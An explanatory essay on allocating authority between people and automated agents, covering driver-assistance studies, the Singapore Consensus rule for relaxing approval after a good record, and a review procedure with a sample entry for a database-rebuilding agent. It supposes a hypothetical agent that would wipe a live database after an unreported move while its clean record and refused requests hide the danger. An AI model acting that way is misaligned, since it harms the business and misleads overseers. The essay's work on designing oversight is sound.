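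Reviewers have little guidance on adaptive systems. Dickerson and colleagues report that an assessment of the US nuclear regulator's guidance found it adequate for reviewing how these systems monitor themselves and detect failures, but not for reviewing triggers or operators' changing roles.

Many designers hold that a person must always have final authority, which would rule out letting a machine take control. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, used probability to argue that this principle depends on the situation. In their example, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver doesn't react. Her own car can warn her or apply the brakes. The chance of preventing an accident is:

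- with a warning: P(detects danger) × P(detects that she isn't braking) × P(she responds in time)
- with automatic braking: P(detects danger) × P(detects that she isn't braking)

With invented values of 95%, 99% and 70%, the warning prevents about 66% of accidents and automatic braking about 94%. Braking can never do worse on this measure because it has one fewer step that can fail. But both systems raise the same number of false alarms, and needless braking may cause a car behind to hit the driver's car, while a needless warning mostly annoys her.

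Inagaki and Sheridan also describe simulator experiments in which a driver starts to change lanes as a faster car approaches from behind. Drivers accepted automatic braking well, but they were less willing to accept a system that blocked their steering, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did and never made a mistake in the simulation. The researchers suggest that people more readily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. One compromise is to stiffen the steering wheel, so that the driver can still change lanes by using more force.

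A needless pause of the server agent does far less harm than a needless wipe, which suggests making the agent's authority easier to reduce than to increase. Any engineer or approved script may reduce it at once, but only the manager who owns the limit may increase it. When a script blocks an engineer's command, she should be able to override the block if the storage system has kept a copy of the data. If no copy exists, the block should hold until a second engineer has looked at the machine.

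Handing control to a person can fail as well. The HAVEit researchers warn of a gap in which the driver believes the car is in control while the software has already passed control to her. Their car gave up control only after detecting that she had taken over, for example by holding the wheel and steering. If she didn't respond, it came to a safe stop. The server agent should likewise treat a handover as complete only when an engineer accepts it, and until then leave both databases running and change nothing.

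### Relaxing approval after a good record

Authority also shifts slowly, as people come to trust a system. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) proposes scoring each team member on capability, predictability and integrity, and reassigning functions during a mission as the scores change. The scores rose and fell in a test with four simulated agents in a maze, but no people took part, so the simulation offers no evidence about how a real team would behave.

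The companion report to the Singapore Consensus contains a simpler rule that companies could apply today. An agent's developer and the organisation using it may relax the approvals it needs only after it has proved reliable. The report also tells organisations to consider how risky and reversible each action is.

There is a good case for this rule. Approving every action tires reviewers, and if the requirement never changes, nobody has a reason to collect evidence. A record of performance is also a better basis for trust than a developer's advertising or a manager's impression.

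But an agent's record may not hold outside the conditions in which it was earned. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and also classified new photographs correctly. It was detecting the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves, so its record would have stayed excellent until it was shown a husky in the snow.

The server agent could build up a similar record. Suppose it completes 400 rebuilds in a year without a fault. Its failure rate under those conditions is then probably below 0.75%, by the rule of thumb for clean samples. But the shop moves its main database only about once every two years, at unpredictable times, so a given year has about a 61% chance (e^−0.5) of containing no move. An agent that would wipe the live database after every unreported move therefore has at least a 61% chance of finishing its first year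 without a fault and qualifying for less supervision.

Human approval can also make an agent's record look better than it is. If the engineer on call refuses three bad rebuilds during the year, the shop's logs may contain no accidents. The shop has to count those refusals as failures by the agent before it stops requiring an engineer's approval.

Defenders of the rule could fairly reply that people earn promotion in the same way, and that a company that ignored all past performance could never relax its oversight. A record should justify less oversight only under the conditions it covers. A year of clean rebuilds with a current inventory is a reason to drop approval while the inventory is current. To drop it more widely, the shop should test the agent after moves that nobody has reported. Twenty such tests without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%,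 but the shop would learn more about this danger from them than from the 400 ordinary rebuilds.

The Singapore rule needs this limit to be sensible rather than risky. The companion report acknowledges that agents which change through experience need risk assessments that account for their continuing change, and it calls for research on which practices remain effective in real use.

### A review procedure

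A company can build the limit into a regular review. The procedure below is justified for permissions that could cause serious harm, but would be excessive for an agent that tidies log files.

1. **Write down each assumption with an owner and an expiry date.** The owner should be the person most likely to learn that the assumption has become false, which is often not the most senior one. When the date passes, the permission lapses automatically. To renew it, the owner has to attach new evidence, such as a fresh reading from both databases, because a signature alone is too easy to give.

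2. **List the events that force an early review.** These should include a new model, new tools or credentials, a change in the environment, and a near miss. A developer may replace the model behind an agent without changing the product's name, so the contract should require notice. A near miss includes a bad request that somebody refused in time. Approval goes back to the stricter setting as soon as the event happens, and stays there until the review is over.

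3. **Test people and the agent together under disruption.** The shop could move a test database without updating the inventory, switch off the staff message system and start the exercise at 3 a.m. Testing the agent in the morning and the engineer in the afternoon would miss the faults that arise between them. Somebody who didn't write the assumptions should design the disruption, since the purpose is to find the ones that nobody wrote down.

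4. **Keep a way to return the function to people.** The shop needs named engineers who still rebuild a database by hand every few months, because skills fade without practice. It also needs to time how long they take to remove the agent's credentials and finish a half-completed job. If nobody can take the function back, the company should not let the agent do anything whose failure it couldn't absorb.

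5. **Decide whether to widen, keep or narrow the agent's authority, and record why.** The manager who benefits from faster rebuilds should not be the only person to approve a wider permission. The record should include the reason for any remaining human role.

An entry for the server agent might look like this. The names of roles would be names of people in a real one.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
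| Function | Approve or refuse any wipe of db-1 or db-2 |
| Holder | The engineer on call |
| Who answers for the limit | The infrastructure manager, who allowed the agent to request wipes |
| Why a person holds it | Nobody has yet shown that the agent can detect an unreported database move |
| Means | The request shows the newest order on each machine, read within the last minute; the storage system blocks the wipe until she approves; she may refuse without asking anyone |
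| Assumption 1 | The inventory lists the right machine as the standby. Owner: whoever last moved a database. Expires after 7 days |
| Assumption 2 | The order-time script reads the table that receives new orders. Owner: the engineer in charge of the order system. Expires after 90 days |
| Assumption 3 | The storage system can restore a wiped disk for 30 days. Owner: the storage engineer. Expires after 90 days without a successful test |
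| Events that force a review | A new model or new credentials for the agent; a database move; a change to the order system; any refused wipe |
| Who may tighten the rule | Any engineer, or the order-time script, at once |
| Who may relax it | The infrastructure manager together with a database engineer, after a joint test |
| Joint test | Every three months, with at least one unreported move and one test at night |
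| Way back | Two engineers who have each rebuilt a test database by hand in the last three months |
| Next full review | 1 March 2027 |

With this entry in force, the move would have led to a review if the engineer who made it had reported it. If he had forgotten, the seven-day limit would still have blocked the wipe.
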